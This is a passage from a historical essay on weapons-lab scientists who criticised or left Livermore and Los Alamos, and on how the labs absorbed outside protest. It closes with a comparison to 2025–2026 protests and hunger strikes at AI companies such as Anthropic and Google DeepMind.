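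Woodruff gave up his post on 29 October 1985. In a grievance to the president of the University of California in April 1987, he wrote that staying on would have lent his credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements, and that he had been "left with no other ethical choice". He also accused Batzel of demoting him to "analyst", an entry-level position, and barring him from assignments that would make him visible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). A university official who looked into his allegations about Teller and Wood called the matter a valid difference of opinion between optimists and a more conservative scientist.

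The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated and reported in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) that the laboratory's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of the ones he was challenging. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff had sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum describing two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with the predictions.

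But GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard of comparison and did not check whether they were correct. It could therefore show that Teller was not alone in his optimism, but not that the optimism was justified. It also did not look for official statements resembling his most extravagant claim, about the desk. Batzel had told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported that claim.

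Hardman (2016), in an essay in *UC Berkeley*, reports that five of the eight scientists involved in the audit's interviews later complained that the auditors had misrepresented them. One of the auditors took a better-paid job at Livermore soon after the report came out. A congressman demanded a retraction and GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. The case against Teller doesn't depend on those interviews, because his own letters show him describing an untested idea to an arms negotiator as likely to become "a really telling strategic defense technology".

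Some also doubted that the laser had worked at all. Gould writes that by April 1984 the sensors used to detect the beam were known to be faulty, and that a test that August confirmed the problem. DeWitt spent the next few years making sure government officials knew about it. Gould and the other signatories admired DeWitt, but GAO also found that Wood had briefed the CIA in April 1985 using test results that Livermore later decided were wrong.

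In February 1985 Woodruff called the Super-Excalibur weapon "a very good idea" that the laboratory should develop as rapidly as possible, but he warned that it was much too early to sell it as anything more than a concept. Nothing in his complaint about the sales pitch suggests that the protesters at the gates had influenced him.

The Southern California Federation of Scientists, an outside group whose members mostly opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, received Woodruff's letter of complaint anonymously in the post and gave it to the press. Woodruff called the release "totally inappropriate". Plotkin (1988), the federation's co-chair, later wrote that the group was proud to have published the material over Woodruff's strenuous objections.

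The publicity gave officials a new reason to dismiss him. In 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington said that opponents of missile defence were using Woodruff and that scientists should fight out their disagreements inside the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff had tried to do that for almost two years before he gave up his post. He replied that he did not want to damage the laboratory but put his country and principles above it. By then he was running Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, a better job than his earlier one as an analyst, but he suspected people of keeping information from him and had put his house up for sale. In 1990 he left for Los Alamos.

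### The inventor who went to MIT

Peter Hagelstein, whose design had made the X-ray laser look feasible, left Livermore in the autumn of 1986. He had arrived at 20, hoping to build a laser that would let doctors see the molecules inside cells. Time wrote that he found himself in what some called a "bomb shop". The barbed wire and armed guards nearly made him turn back, but he met interesting people and stayed. His doctoral thesis was about making X-ray lasers without a nuclear explosion, though Broad noticed that it listed weapons from science fiction novels among the possible uses.

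He resigned, sold his house, told the laboratory he had the flu and went into hiding, according to a press extract in The Scientist's *So They Say*. He then joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had studied, to teach and do non-military research.

Hagelstein refused to give his reasons for leaving Livermore, and his colleagues disagreed about them. Those at MIT said he disliked Livermore's management style, was troubled by weapons research and wanted to return to a university, though one of them, Richard Adler, thought Hagelstein had got over his worries about weapons. Steve Maxon, who worked on the laser at Livermore, doubted that morality had much to do with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986). He had seen Hagelstein enjoy both the laboratory and the underground experiments. But Maxon had some reason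 to hope that the programme's best-known inventor had not left on principle.

Hagelstein probably did not break completely with military work. By 1989 he had joined the Jasons, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department. That spring he visited Livermore and met Teller and Wood, who encouraged him to study cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature. According to Weinberger's *Warming Up to Cold Fusion* (2004), Hagelstein later left the Jasons because of cold fusion rather than weapons. Somebody can dislike designing weapons and still be willing to advise the Pentagon, so Adler's colleagues may have been right that he left for several reasons. None of the colleagues who discussed his departure with reporters mentioned the protests.

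Thomas Ramos, an X-ray laser designer, also gave up designing weapons after about ten years and went to work on arms control. He helped prepare the energy secretary for meetings on the American position in talks with the Soviet Union, then moved to the Pentagon as an adviser on nuclear weapons, according to the Livermore Lab Foundation (2022). He was still proud of Livermore's weapons programme more than thirty years later, which suggests that he did not leave because of a crisis of conscience.

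### Two resignations over weapons work

The clearest moral objections came from two men who said that Livermore had misled them about the job. Andreas Toupadakis, a Greek-born chemist, had seen people mishandle plutonium at Los Alamos. He moved to Livermore in August 1998 to do environmental work, believing that the country was dismantling its nuclear weapons and needed help with the waste, but managers expected him to help maintain the weapons. He told a public hearing in December 1999 that he refused and that within a week he was in a cubicle one floor down. *Two Whistleblowers Quit Lab* (Kelley, 2000), a newsletter article for Tri-Valley CAREs, quotes his testimony.

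Toupadakis looked for environmental or nonproliferation work at the laboratory but decided that everything there supported weapons directly or indirectly. That is a much broader definition of weapons work than most employees used. He applied it in the open letter he published when he resigned in January 2000, asking secretaries and custodians as well as scientists to withhold their skills. Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *Scientist quits Lawrence Livermore Lab and Condemns Nuclear Weapons* reproduces his explanation that his conscience did not allow him to develop or maintain the weapons. He gave up a permanent job at $91,000 a year and began teaching part-time for a small fraction of that, without health insurance.

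Jacqueline Cabasso, who ran an anti-nuclear legal group, said that no scientist in the prime of a career had before left a permanent, well-paid job in the weapons programme to join the peace movement wholeheartedly. Her comment appears in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Scientist's Resignation Raises Questions About Nuclear Policy*. Activists had been appealing to Livermore's employees for about twenty years and would have been glad to publicise an earlier example. If they knew of none, such resignations must have been very rare, or those who resigned kept away from the movement.

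Others had joined the movement, but not in the middle of a scientific career. Donald King, whom the Los Alamos Study Group quotes from Gusterson's book, was an administrator. The former senior employee who told The Christian Science Monitor in 1983 that years of protest had worn him down had also left Livermore for the freeze campaign. He and King may be the same man.

By his own account, Toupadakis became troubled when he learned what his job was, and the movement gave him an audience afterwards. He did not say that demonstrators had changed his mind.

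Activists influenced Isaac Trotts, a 25-year-old programmer, more directly. Livermore hired him in October 2000, at $85,000 a year, to write software for viewing simulated nuclear explosions. He was uneasy from the start, but he understood from the recruiters that he would be helping to keep old weapons safe and reliable and that nobody was developing new ones. Once he had the job, he searched the internet for information about stockpile stewardship and found the websites of groups that monitored the laboratories. *Engineer Quits, Blasts Livermore Lab* (Perlman, 2001) reported that he learned much of what he knew about changes to the warheads from government documents that Tri-Valley CAREs had obtained.

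In February 2001 he came across a State Department report that credited the computing programme he worked for with helping to make the B61 bomb able to penetrate the earth. He called it the "smoking gun" and resigned two days later. The following month he spoke at two press conferences, one at the laboratory's visitors' centre. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Livermore Lab Scientist Quits, Calls Lab Deceptive* (2001) announced that he was encouraging others to refuse weapons work.

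The laboratory denied deceiving Trotts. Spokesmen said that Los Alamos had modified the B61, that changes to existing weapons had openly been part of stewardship since 1993, and that these changes did not affect the nuclear components. One spokesman conceded that modifications could include new capabilities and that some Livermore scientists in the same programme worked on such modifications. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether an old bomb modified to burrow into the ground counts as a new weapon. A recruiter could have sincerely told Trotts that nobody was developing new weapons and still misled him.

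Trotts is the best-documented case of activists helping to change an employee's mind, which they did with documents rather than a blockade. He was unusually easy to persuade because he had been in the job for only about four months, had arrived with doubts, and did not yet have a security clearance. A designer with twenty years of successful tests would have had much more to give up, and could have read the same State Department report as good news.

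### A safety report and an article

David Lappa had worked at Livermore for twenty years when managers put him on a team investigating safety violations in the plutonium building. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction and give everyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation. Workers had broken the rules 15 times while machining plutonium for an experiment. Lappa found evidence that some of them had knowingly exceeded the safety limits, and he refused to sign the final report because it buried that evidence.

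Lappa's managers then gave him a poor rating, moved him into a former closet and denied him a transfer, according to Kelley. She was writing for a group that opposed the laboratory, but the US Labor Department also ruled in 1998 that Livermore had retaliated against him. Lappa sued and resigned in early 2000, calling the workplace "unbearably hostile". His dispute was about safety and could have arisen at a civilian reactor. Four years later, Les Miklosy and Luciana Messina similarly claimed that Livermore had pushed them out for raising safety concerns about its giant laser. Management replied that it had fired Miklosy for poor performance and that Messina had quit, as EHS Today's *Were Whistleblowers Fired for Pointing Out Safety Problems at National Lab?* (2004) reported.

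James Doyle, a political scientist who had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years, went much further in print than DeWitt or Kidder had. His job was mostly to help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and verify cuts in them. In his spare time he wrote an article arguing that deterrence was a "myth" and that the world had escaped several nuclear disasters during the Cold War by luck. He pointed out that Egypt, Syria and Iraq had attacked Israel and that Argentina had attacked Britain, although Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons. The article attacked the argument that most of the Los Alamos staff used to justify their work, though a designer there could reply that deterrence was meant to prevent a far bigger war.

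Doyle showed a draft to a senior manager who, as Doyle remembers it, told him to balance his views with arguments for nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers confirmed that the article contained no secrets, and the journal Survival published it online on 1 February 2013. Within a week, security officers came to his desk. Three trained reviewers again found nothing secret, but the chief classification officer overruled them and declared the article classified, although it was already public. Doyle refused to hand over his home computer until officials told him he would lose a day's pay for every day he refused. The laboratory suspended his clearance for a month.

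Los Alamos later withdrew Doyle's access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. His lawyer told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that Doyle could have appealed a revocation, but that the laboratory had instead stopped sponsoring his access, which left him nothing to appeal. In July 2014, the day after the Center asked the government about the case, Los Alamos dismissed him. Officials told him that his dismissal was part of a round of layoffs.

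Doyle believed the laboratory had used secrecy to punish him, and the timing makes that plausible. One complaint about the article had come from a scientist in the weapons directorate and another from the staff of a congressional committee, while Los Alamos was hoping for money to build a $6.5 billion plutonium factory. But the Energy Department and the State Department agreed that the article contained classified information. A manager told the Center that officials had long disagreed about whether the material should be secret. An internal review concluded that Doyle and the people who classified his article had acted in good faith.

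Even if the reviewers were honest, someone else could have used their decision as an excuse to fire him. Experts supported him in a letter to the Energy Department, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published. According to the Committee of Concerned Scientists, the official in charge of the laboratories then asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the dismissal was retaliation.

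An employee at Los Alamos, who thought the article was well argued, said that Doyle's rejection of deterrence had upset managers but not the scientists he worked with, who expected the laboratory to respect open inquiry. The managers seem to have worried most about what Congress would think, and protesters had little to do with either group's reaction.

### The known cases and the quiet ones

The table lists the critics and the departures, in rough order of date.

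| Name | Role | Year | Stated reason | Evidence that protest played a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh DeWitt | Physicist, Livermore | Critic from the mid-1970s, retired 1996 | The weapons establishment wanted the arms race to continue | None; he began before the large protests |
| Ray Kidder | Weapons designer, Livermore | Public critic from 1979 | The arsenal could stay reliable without tests | None; his argument was technical |
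| Former senior employee | Livermore | Left by 1983 | Joined the freeze campaign | Strong; he said years of protest had worn him down |
| Donald King | Administrator, Livermore | Left by 1996 | Joined the anti-nuclear movement | Possible; unclear whether activists influenced him before he quit |
| Roy Woodruff | Head of weapons work, Livermore | Gave up his post in 1985, left in 1990 | Exaggerated claims for the X-ray laser | None; outside critics publicised his complaint |
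| Peter Hagelstein | X-ray laser designer, Livermore | Left in 1986 | Declined to give one | None in his colleagues' accounts |
| Andreas Toupadakis | Chemist, Livermore | Resigned in 2000 | Conscience; expected environmental work | Weak; activists publicised his resignation |
| David Lappa | Engineer, Livermore | Resigned in 2000 | Retaliation after he refused to sign a safety report | None |
| Isaac Trotts | Programmer, Livermore | Resigned in 2001 | Recruiters misled him about weapons development | Strong; he relied on activists' documents |
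| James Doyle | Political scientist, Los Alamos | Dismissed in 2014 | Layoffs, said officials; retaliation, said Doyle | None |

Toupadakis and Trotts resigned because they thought the work was wrong, and King and the former senior employee probably did too. Woodruff and Lappa objected to what they saw as dishonesty, and neither said nuclear weapons were immoral. DeWitt, Kidder and Doyle disputed policy and wanted to keep their jobs. Hagelstein could belong with the moral objectors or with the many people who leave a laboratory for a university.

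Protest clearly mattered in only two of these cases. Even that count may exaggerate its influence, because activists helped publicise several of the cases. They organised Trotts's press conferences and spread Toupadakis's letter, and they would have had less reason to draw attention to someone who resigned over the same doubts but disliked the peace movement.

Livermore and Los Alamos each had about 8,000 employees in 1989, so the numbers in the table are tiny. Far more people left for ordinary reasons. Around the time that Toupadakis and Lappa resigned, Livermore's laser programme had an uncertain budget, and its scientists wondered whether it would survive another year. *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* cites laboratory records showing that 30 of the programme's staff left Livermore and 36 transferred to other programmes in the months after October 1999. The programme lost more people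 in those months than the table lists for four decades.

Nobody has published a survey of people who left, so the number of known objectors can't be used to calculate a resignation rate. If 5 per cent of Livermore's staff had left each year, 400 people would have left annually, or 8,000 over the two decades that ended with Trotts's resignation. If moral doubts had influenced one in a hundred of them, there would have been 80 such departures, and the table would have missed nearly all of them. The true figure could also be much lower.

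Doubters had good reasons to leave quietly. They might need a reference or another job that required a clearance, and many had friends who still worked at the laboratory. The Woodruff and Doyle cases showed that employees could suffer when their complaints became public. Someone who left for several reasons could mention only the new job.

Others stopped working on weapons but stayed at their laboratories, since both did plenty of other research. Nobody would count such a transfer as a protest. The man who crouched in terror at an above-ground test later gave up weapons work, and outsiders know this only because he told an anthropologist.

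## How the laboratories absorbed protest through the university, the town and the test ban

Few employees left because of protest, and most of those who stayed kept their convictions. But activists also put pressure on the university that managed the laboratories, the town beside the Livermore laboratory, and the politicians who funded nuclear tests, with some results. The laboratories absorbed much of this pressure by answering their critics or conceding something while continuing the weapons work.

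### The university contract

The University of California's governing board, the regents, had to vote every five years on whether to keep managing the laboratories. Members of the Conversion Project told Science for the People that they liked this target because it gave them local officials they could challenge directly. The laboratories' staff were also officially university employees.

The dispute over whether the university should run the laboratories began during the Vietnam War. In 1970 a faculty committee advised keeping them only if the university took more control, and professors voted 2,278 to 1,712 against cutting the tie. The next contract changed very little, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989).

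Charles Schwartz, a physics professor at Berkeley, tried to reach Livermore's employees directly. In *Charles Schwartz* (Aaserud, 1987), he recalled driving to the laboratory early in the morning with a group of students, around 1968 or 1969, and handing leaflets into cars from the middle of the road. In April 1970 his group led a picket of 500 people there. Another day, six of them drove out hoping to have lunch in the cafeteria, which was in an unclassified area, and talk to the staff about bombs and the war, but guards on full alert kept them out. Schwartz reported in *Report of Activities from Berkeley* (1970) that the university's president told them laboratory rules did not allow political activity.

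Schwartz had more success at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, on the hill above the campus, which did no weapons work. In the summer of 1970 he announced lunchtime talks there on science and society. The director locked the auditorium and suspended him. Schwartz went to court and won, and the laboratory changed its policy within a year or two, but he never got his summer job back. The new policy did not apply at Livermore, where managers were still refusing activists an auditorium in 1979. (The summary that accompanies Schwartz's oral history mistakenly places the Berkeley free-speech protests at Livermore.)

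By 1976 the new governor, Jerry Brown, openly doubted whether a university should run bomb laboratories, and the Conversion Project was demanding that they switch to peaceful research. Under pressure from both, the university's president, David Saxon, appointed a committee. Its members agreed in 1978 that the university should keep its contract to run the laboratories, but most wanted significant changes, including a board of overseers made up of regents. The Department of Energy objected and the university dropped the idea, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy on the University's Relations* (1996). Instead, Saxon's office appointed a special assistant for laboratory affairs and reorganised two committees.

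In 1978, Schwartz and others occupied university president Saxon's office overnight. Schwartz said they did so because Saxon refused to hold a public debate about the laboratories. Police arrested them for trespass. A jury heard a week of testimony, including two hours from Saxon, and acquitted all six defendants. One juror later joined the Conversion Project.

Brown, who sat on the board as governor, told the regents in 1980 that the university was a cover that let the laboratories do pretty much what they wanted. He said the regents were competent to handle parking tickets and student housing but lacked the wisdom and time for nuclear weapons. The board, which included many people he had appointed, still voted 15 to 5 to renew, as the Los Angeles Times' *Regents Will Ask Selves* reported before the next renewal in 1985. The Conversion Project considered him a weak ally and complained that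 Saxon and most of the regents had watered down his separate proposal for stricter oversight.

Brown was right that the university did little managing. When state legislators asked what the two laboratories cost to run, university officials said they didn't have the figures, and the activists provided them. James Kane, the university's liaison with the laboratories, admitted in 1985, "We don't do a lot of managing."

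But ending the university's contract might not have limited the weapons work much either. The federal government owned the sites, decided what work to do there, and could have hired another contractor. One regent asked whether the public would prefer Union Carbide, a chemical company. Losing the university would probably have hurt recruitment, since officials said its involvement attracted top scientists. It would also have shown the staff that other academics no longer wanted to be associated with their work.

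The university's defenders also argued that its management protected dissent. A Livermore spokesman said in September 1985 that staff could call President Reagan's missile shield impractical without risking their jobs. A month later Roy Woodruff resigned his post because of exaggerated claims for the X-ray laser, and he later accused the director of demoting him. In Clemmitt's *U. Of California Debates Its Role In Managing Federal Weapons Labs*, Walter Kohn, a physicist on the 1989 faculty committee, said that nobody had ever documented more open discussion at these laboratories than at ones under other management. The 1996 committee added that Hugh DeWitt had lost his security clearance over an article whose contents had already appeared in the Congressional Record.

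In 1988 the state legislature passed a non-binding resolution that called on the university to supervise the laboratories better and allow dissent. Assemblyman Tom Hayden, who had spoken at the 1970 picket led by Schwartz's group, wrote the resolution. The university had one person monitoring two laboratories with about 15,000 employees, and it agreed to add three more monitors. Hayden wanted the new monitors to have no past connection to the laboratories, but a university vice president said they were "overwhelmingly likely" to be current or former laboratory employees, because nobody else would understand the projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Will Increase Its Supervision of Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*.

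In 1990 professors voted by 64 to 36 per cent to phase out the contracts, with nearly half the faculty taking part. A faculty leader reported the result to the regents as 28 per cent for, 15 per cent against and 57 per cent "other", apparently counting non-voters as "other". The university's president, David Gardner, recommended renewal anyway. Schwartz spent a day trying to see him, and police arrested Schwartz again when he refused to leave at closing time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC President Asks Renewal of Pacts for Weapon Labs*.

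The regents approved the new contracts in November 1992 by 16 votes to 1. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Renews Pacts With Energy, Weapons Labs* (1992) reported that the fees paid to the university would rise from $13 million a year to about $30 million, partly to cover the risk that it would have to pay for accidents. The university also promised more academic freedom and a new oversight panel of professors and experts, changes that critics called cosmetic.

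Some of the contract money went to things the critics wanted. The Department of Energy had already added $5 million to the previous contract for non-nuclear research and a peace studies programme, to appease unhappy professors, according to The Scientist. By 1996 the university's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation was getting about half of its $2 million annual budget from the laboratory contract, so professors who studied disarmament there had a reason to want the university to keep the laboratories. The 1996 faculty committee thought the institute did important work, but described its funding as part of a bargain to win faculty support for renewal.

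After twenty years of argument, the university had more overseers and more money, and it still held the contract to manage the laboratories. These changes probably made the contract easier to defend. The 1996 committee found that the university still did not really manage the laboratories and recommended another faculty vote on giving them up.

### Posters in the visitor centre

Livermore's managers were at first wary of talking to the Conversion Project. In the week before the Project's 1979 rally, two Japanese Buddhists fasted at the laboratory's visitor centre and beat ceremonial drums from sunrise to sunset. According to the Project, the head of security told one of its members that he knew they were carrying mirrors to blow out the main surveillance camera, and that he could replace the tube in 15 seconds.

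That February, the Project had asked to put literature in the visitor centre and show slides there. Managers offered it the parking area instead. In October a member who worked at the laboratory asked to use an auditorium inside the fence for a Project event, and managers refused. The Project sued in April 1980. In June a judge ordered the laboratory to make room in the visitor centre for the Project's literature and two four-by-six-foot posters, and to let the Project show slides or a film there twice a month.

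An appeals court upheld the order in 1984. White (1984), in *U. C. Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project v. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory*, explained that the visitor centre fell between a public park, where almost anyone may speak, and a prison, where few may. The test was whether the activists' material was basically incompatible with the centre's purpose. That purpose was to inform the public about the laboratory's work, so criticism of the work belonged there. A dissenting judge objected that the laboratory had never let any outside group use the centre and so had not singled out the activists. He worried that the ruling would force Yosemite's information centre to display literature from people who opposed public ownership of land.

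All the judges agreed about the auditorium. Outside groups could use it after hours if an employee sponsored them, a rule the laboratory called neutral. White replied that an employee could refuse to sponsor a group for any reason, including dislike of its opinions, and that managers had no written standards for approving requests. He thought that even an employee who sympathised with the laboratory's critics would probably not feel free to ask their employer to let them in. White was assuming this, but it fits Gusterson's finding that scientists avoided peace meetings for fear of looking suspect.

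Managers did grant the employee's request once the lawsuit had begun. The economist Seymour Melman and Rear Admiral Gene LaRocque, of the Center for Defense Information, discussed the arms race in the auditorium one evening, and the Project showed the film *War Without Winners*. Its members could hardly believe that they had held a public forum inside the laboratory. They told Science for the People in 1981 that an employee still had to make each request, although the 1980 order had removed that condition. Perhaps the laboratory kept its old rule during the appeal.

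Access to the auditorium let curious employees hear the other side without going to a peace group's meeting. But nobody seems to have recorded how many employees came, and the visitor centre mostly served the public. The order also allowed the laboratory to close the auditorium to all outside groups. Members of the Project admitted in 1981 that they had achieved none of their stated goals and that the laboratories, "rolling in money" under Reagan, might have become better at public relations.

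### Neighbours and an incinerator

Marylia Kelley moved to Livermore in 1976 to study journalism at Berkeley, and only slowly realised that the town's main employer designed nuclear weapons. In 1983 she helped found Tri-Valley CAREs (Communities Against a Radioactive Environment). She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019) that the first members included a computer scientist from Sandia, a human resources specialist and a retiree from the Livermore laboratory. The group wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and to find out what was in the local soil and water.

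In the 1980s the laboratory planned a large incinerator for radioactive and toxic waste. *Livermore Decides Not To Blow Its Stack*, in The Scientist, reports that the laboratory announced it wanted to cancel the incinerator and that environmentalists welcomed the decision. John Nuckolls, the director, proposed to build the rest of the waste treatment plant anyway. Kelley says that laboratory officials credited her group with stopping the incinerator. That claim rests on her word. Physics Today printed a laboratory spokesperson's replies to several of her statements, but not to that one. The group's campaign very likely contributed to the decision, since the group had spent years learning how to challenge the laboratory through environmental law.

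Kelley also claims that the group made it acceptable in town to talk about the laboratory. This is harder to check, but employees did talk to the group. She says laboratory scientists advised it informally, explained the technical issues without revealing secrets, and suggested questions for it to ask. One man brought unclassified pictures of nuclear tests to a meeting. He was not convinced the world should get rid of nuclear weapons, but he was sure that somebody outside the laboratory needed to keep an eye on it.

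Pilisuk (1996), a psychologist who supported the group, similarly reports in *Taking on Goliath* that it learned from inside sources about violations of safety rules. At public hearings on the laboratory's environmental impact, critics could fill more than a day with ten-minute speeches. The speakers included former employees and a few current ones, along with doctors, clergy and sometimes children.

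Employees and critics could agree about safety because an employee could object to tritium in the local grapes and still think the country needed the bomb as a deterrent. David Lappa, who resigned after the dispute over a plutonium safety report, had no known objection to Livermore's weapons. Staff also had a personal interest in safety, since they worked closest to the plutonium and many lived in the town. And measurements or regulations could often settle a disagreement about waste, but not one about whether deterrence was moral.

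The same features limited what the group could achieve by campaigning on safety. Pilisuk writes that the rules of the hearings typically excluded testimony about whether the laboratory should keep developing weapons, so officials could hear complaints about waste without reconsidering the weapons work. He credits the campaign with delaying or cancelling major projects and increasing safety monitoring, but adds that the laboratory also began a big effort to publicise its clean-up and non-military research. Cancelling the incinerator limited what the laboratory could do with its waste, but it did not stop warhead design, and a cleaner laboratory was easier for neighbours to accept.

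Helping the group could still be risky. Kelley told Physics Today that when managers learned that one scientist's wife belonged to it, his boss took him into the hall and told him he would never advance. The scientist left for the University of Michigan. A laboratory spokesperson said the lab knew of no such incidents and that employees were free to express their personal views.

Kelley also found that she could no longer use California's public records law to request some Livermore documents after the university stopped being the laboratory's sole manager. A for-profit company now holds the contract. The university, which activists had spent decades calling a fig leaf, was a public institution with some duty to answer their letters.

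### The end of testing

The 1992 halt to nuclear testing affected designers far more than anything the university or the town did. In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson partly credits the anti-nuclear movement for the halt, because the freeze campaign had begun to change public opinion. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended his country's tests for eighteen months and challenged the United States to do the same. Pressure for a ban grew, but the laboratories still won the argument against it in the late 1980s.

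The laboratories had to stop nuclear testing after the Cold War, when the United States no longer needed new warheads. Governments without nuclear weapons were also pressing the nuclear powers to keep their treaty promise to end the arms race. Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator, attached a moratorium on testing to a bill that funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the bill because he believed he needed the accelerator to carry Texas in the 1992 election.

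The dates suggest that protest was not the main cause of the moratorium. The United States went on testing for ten years after the largest blockade at Livermore and stopped within a year of the Soviet Union's collapse. But a halt to testing was one of the freeze campaign's central demands, and the campaign had made the idea familiar long before Congress adopted it. Protest probably helped to bring about the moratorium, but only after the Soviet threat had faded.

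Designers resented the decision. Gusterson told Caldicott that it had made their kind of science a forbidden experiment, and that some were bitter about it. They also worried because nobody knew how to train young designers without tests. The warheads were already close to not working, and designers feared that aging might make them fail.

The moratorium still allowed up to fifteen tests to prepare the arsenal for a permanent ban. President Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, suspected that these might become a way to resume testing permanently, so she made the laboratory directors argue their case against Ray Kidder and his allies in May 1993. The directors brought a full-size model of a nuclear weapon, sliced in half, to teach her how one worked. On the second afternoon, one of them said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without testing if the government gave them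 the same resources as before.

The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, maintains the warheads with simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In Gusterson's essay the director asks for the same resources, but Gusterson told Caldicott that the laboratories wanted more money not to test than they had received to test. The programme's budget began at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by about 2015. At late-1980s rates, a year's tests cost at most about $900 million, so stewardship paid for much more than a substitute for the tests. This comparison leaves out the rest of the laboratories' Cold War budget and does not adjust for inflation.

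Livermore got the world's most powerful laser, and Los Alamos got a machine for studying how the core of a weapon implodes. Both labs got some of the world's fastest supercomputers and could still do underground experiments with plutonium in Nevada. Managers told Gusterson all this gave young designers a new way to develop their judgment and prove it to senior colleagues.

The test ban did limit the laboratories' work, because novel warheads were much riskier to put into service without tests. Congress later limited it further by cancelling a sturdier replacement warhead that Livermore had won a competition to design. Livermore had expected $100 million for a prototype, but Congress refused even $10 million for computer studies.

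Stewardship probably saved weapons design at Livermore. In November 1992 Nuckolls told the regents that, unless a world crisis intervened, less than half of the laboratory's money would go to arms work within a few years. In 1995 a government task force recommended moving weapons design out of Livermore. Clinton kept it there because he had made American support for a test ban treaty conditional on a stewardship programme that could maintain confidence in the arsenal. Kelley thinks that former directors promoted the laser to keep Livermore a full weapons laboratory, when it could have given up secret work as the Berkeley laboratory had. Protesters had wanted a test ban for years, and it became the reason for hiring a new generation of weapons scientists.

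Livermore's designers also changed their minds about testing, though not about the bomb. Gusterson was struck that within a decade they went from insisting that tests were essential to agreeing that they could manage without them. On a later visit, they told him they had great confidence in the weapons, and he saw a banner at the laser that read "stockpile stewardship is working!" One senior designer had been less sure in 1995, when he told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own excellent judgment.

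## How AI company employees justify their work and respond to protesters

Activists have also appealed to the people who build artificial intelligence. Their demonstrations have been far smaller than the Livermore blockades, and their warnings are less likely to surprise the employees. Some researchers at AI companies say publicly that their work could cause human extinction, and many have signed a request for help in slowing it down, but they continue to do it.

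### The protests of 2025 and 2026

On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He gave a security guard a letter asking to meet Dario Amodei, the chief executive. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering people by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global AI race, and he wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Within days Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt development if its competitors did the same. He fainted and ended his fast on medical advice, but the other two continued.

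Reichstadter's statement, which *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* reproduces, calls on employees as well as managers to stop "their reckless actions". On a video call, he told Sheremet how Abraham bargained with God to spare Sodom if there were ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

The protests were larger in 2026. In March, nearly 200 people rallied at Anthropic and demanded that Amodei publicly commit to a pause, Futurism reported. On 11 July, hundreds marched from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as photographs in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) show. Both protests were on a weekend, when most employees were presumably at home.

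The demonstration took place on Thursday 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 100 people stood outside Anthropic's headquarters, and police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Officers then formed a wall across the entrance, according to Pho (2026) in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the crowd, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

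Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike outside the building. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that he wanted Anthropic to stop training AI and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He was on his tenth day on 2 December, when Pho (2026) asked in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* whether the movement was ready for drastic measures. The movement was still small by the standards of the 1980s. Police at Livermore arrested more than 300 times as many people in two days of June 1982 as San Francisco police did that Thursday.

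### What employees said, and to whom

The few first-hand accounts of employees talking to protesters come from the protesters. Trazzi later released a documentary about the London strike, and its announcement, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, reports internal support from DeepMind employees. While he was fasting, he wrote that staff from Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony were among the people who encouraged him on the street. He gave no numbers, and he had a film to promote. The claim is still plausible, because employees can sympathize with a hunger striker without considering resigning.

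One supporter of Reichstadter's hunger strike argued online that Anthropic was a better target than more reckless companies. The supporter reasoned that many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start more arguments inside the company. That may have happened, but no employee seems to have described such an argument in public.

Nobody has published a study of these companies like Gusterson's of Livermore. The closest survey that reporters cite is a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. The poll covered the field in general, not company staff specifically, and included no questions about protesters.

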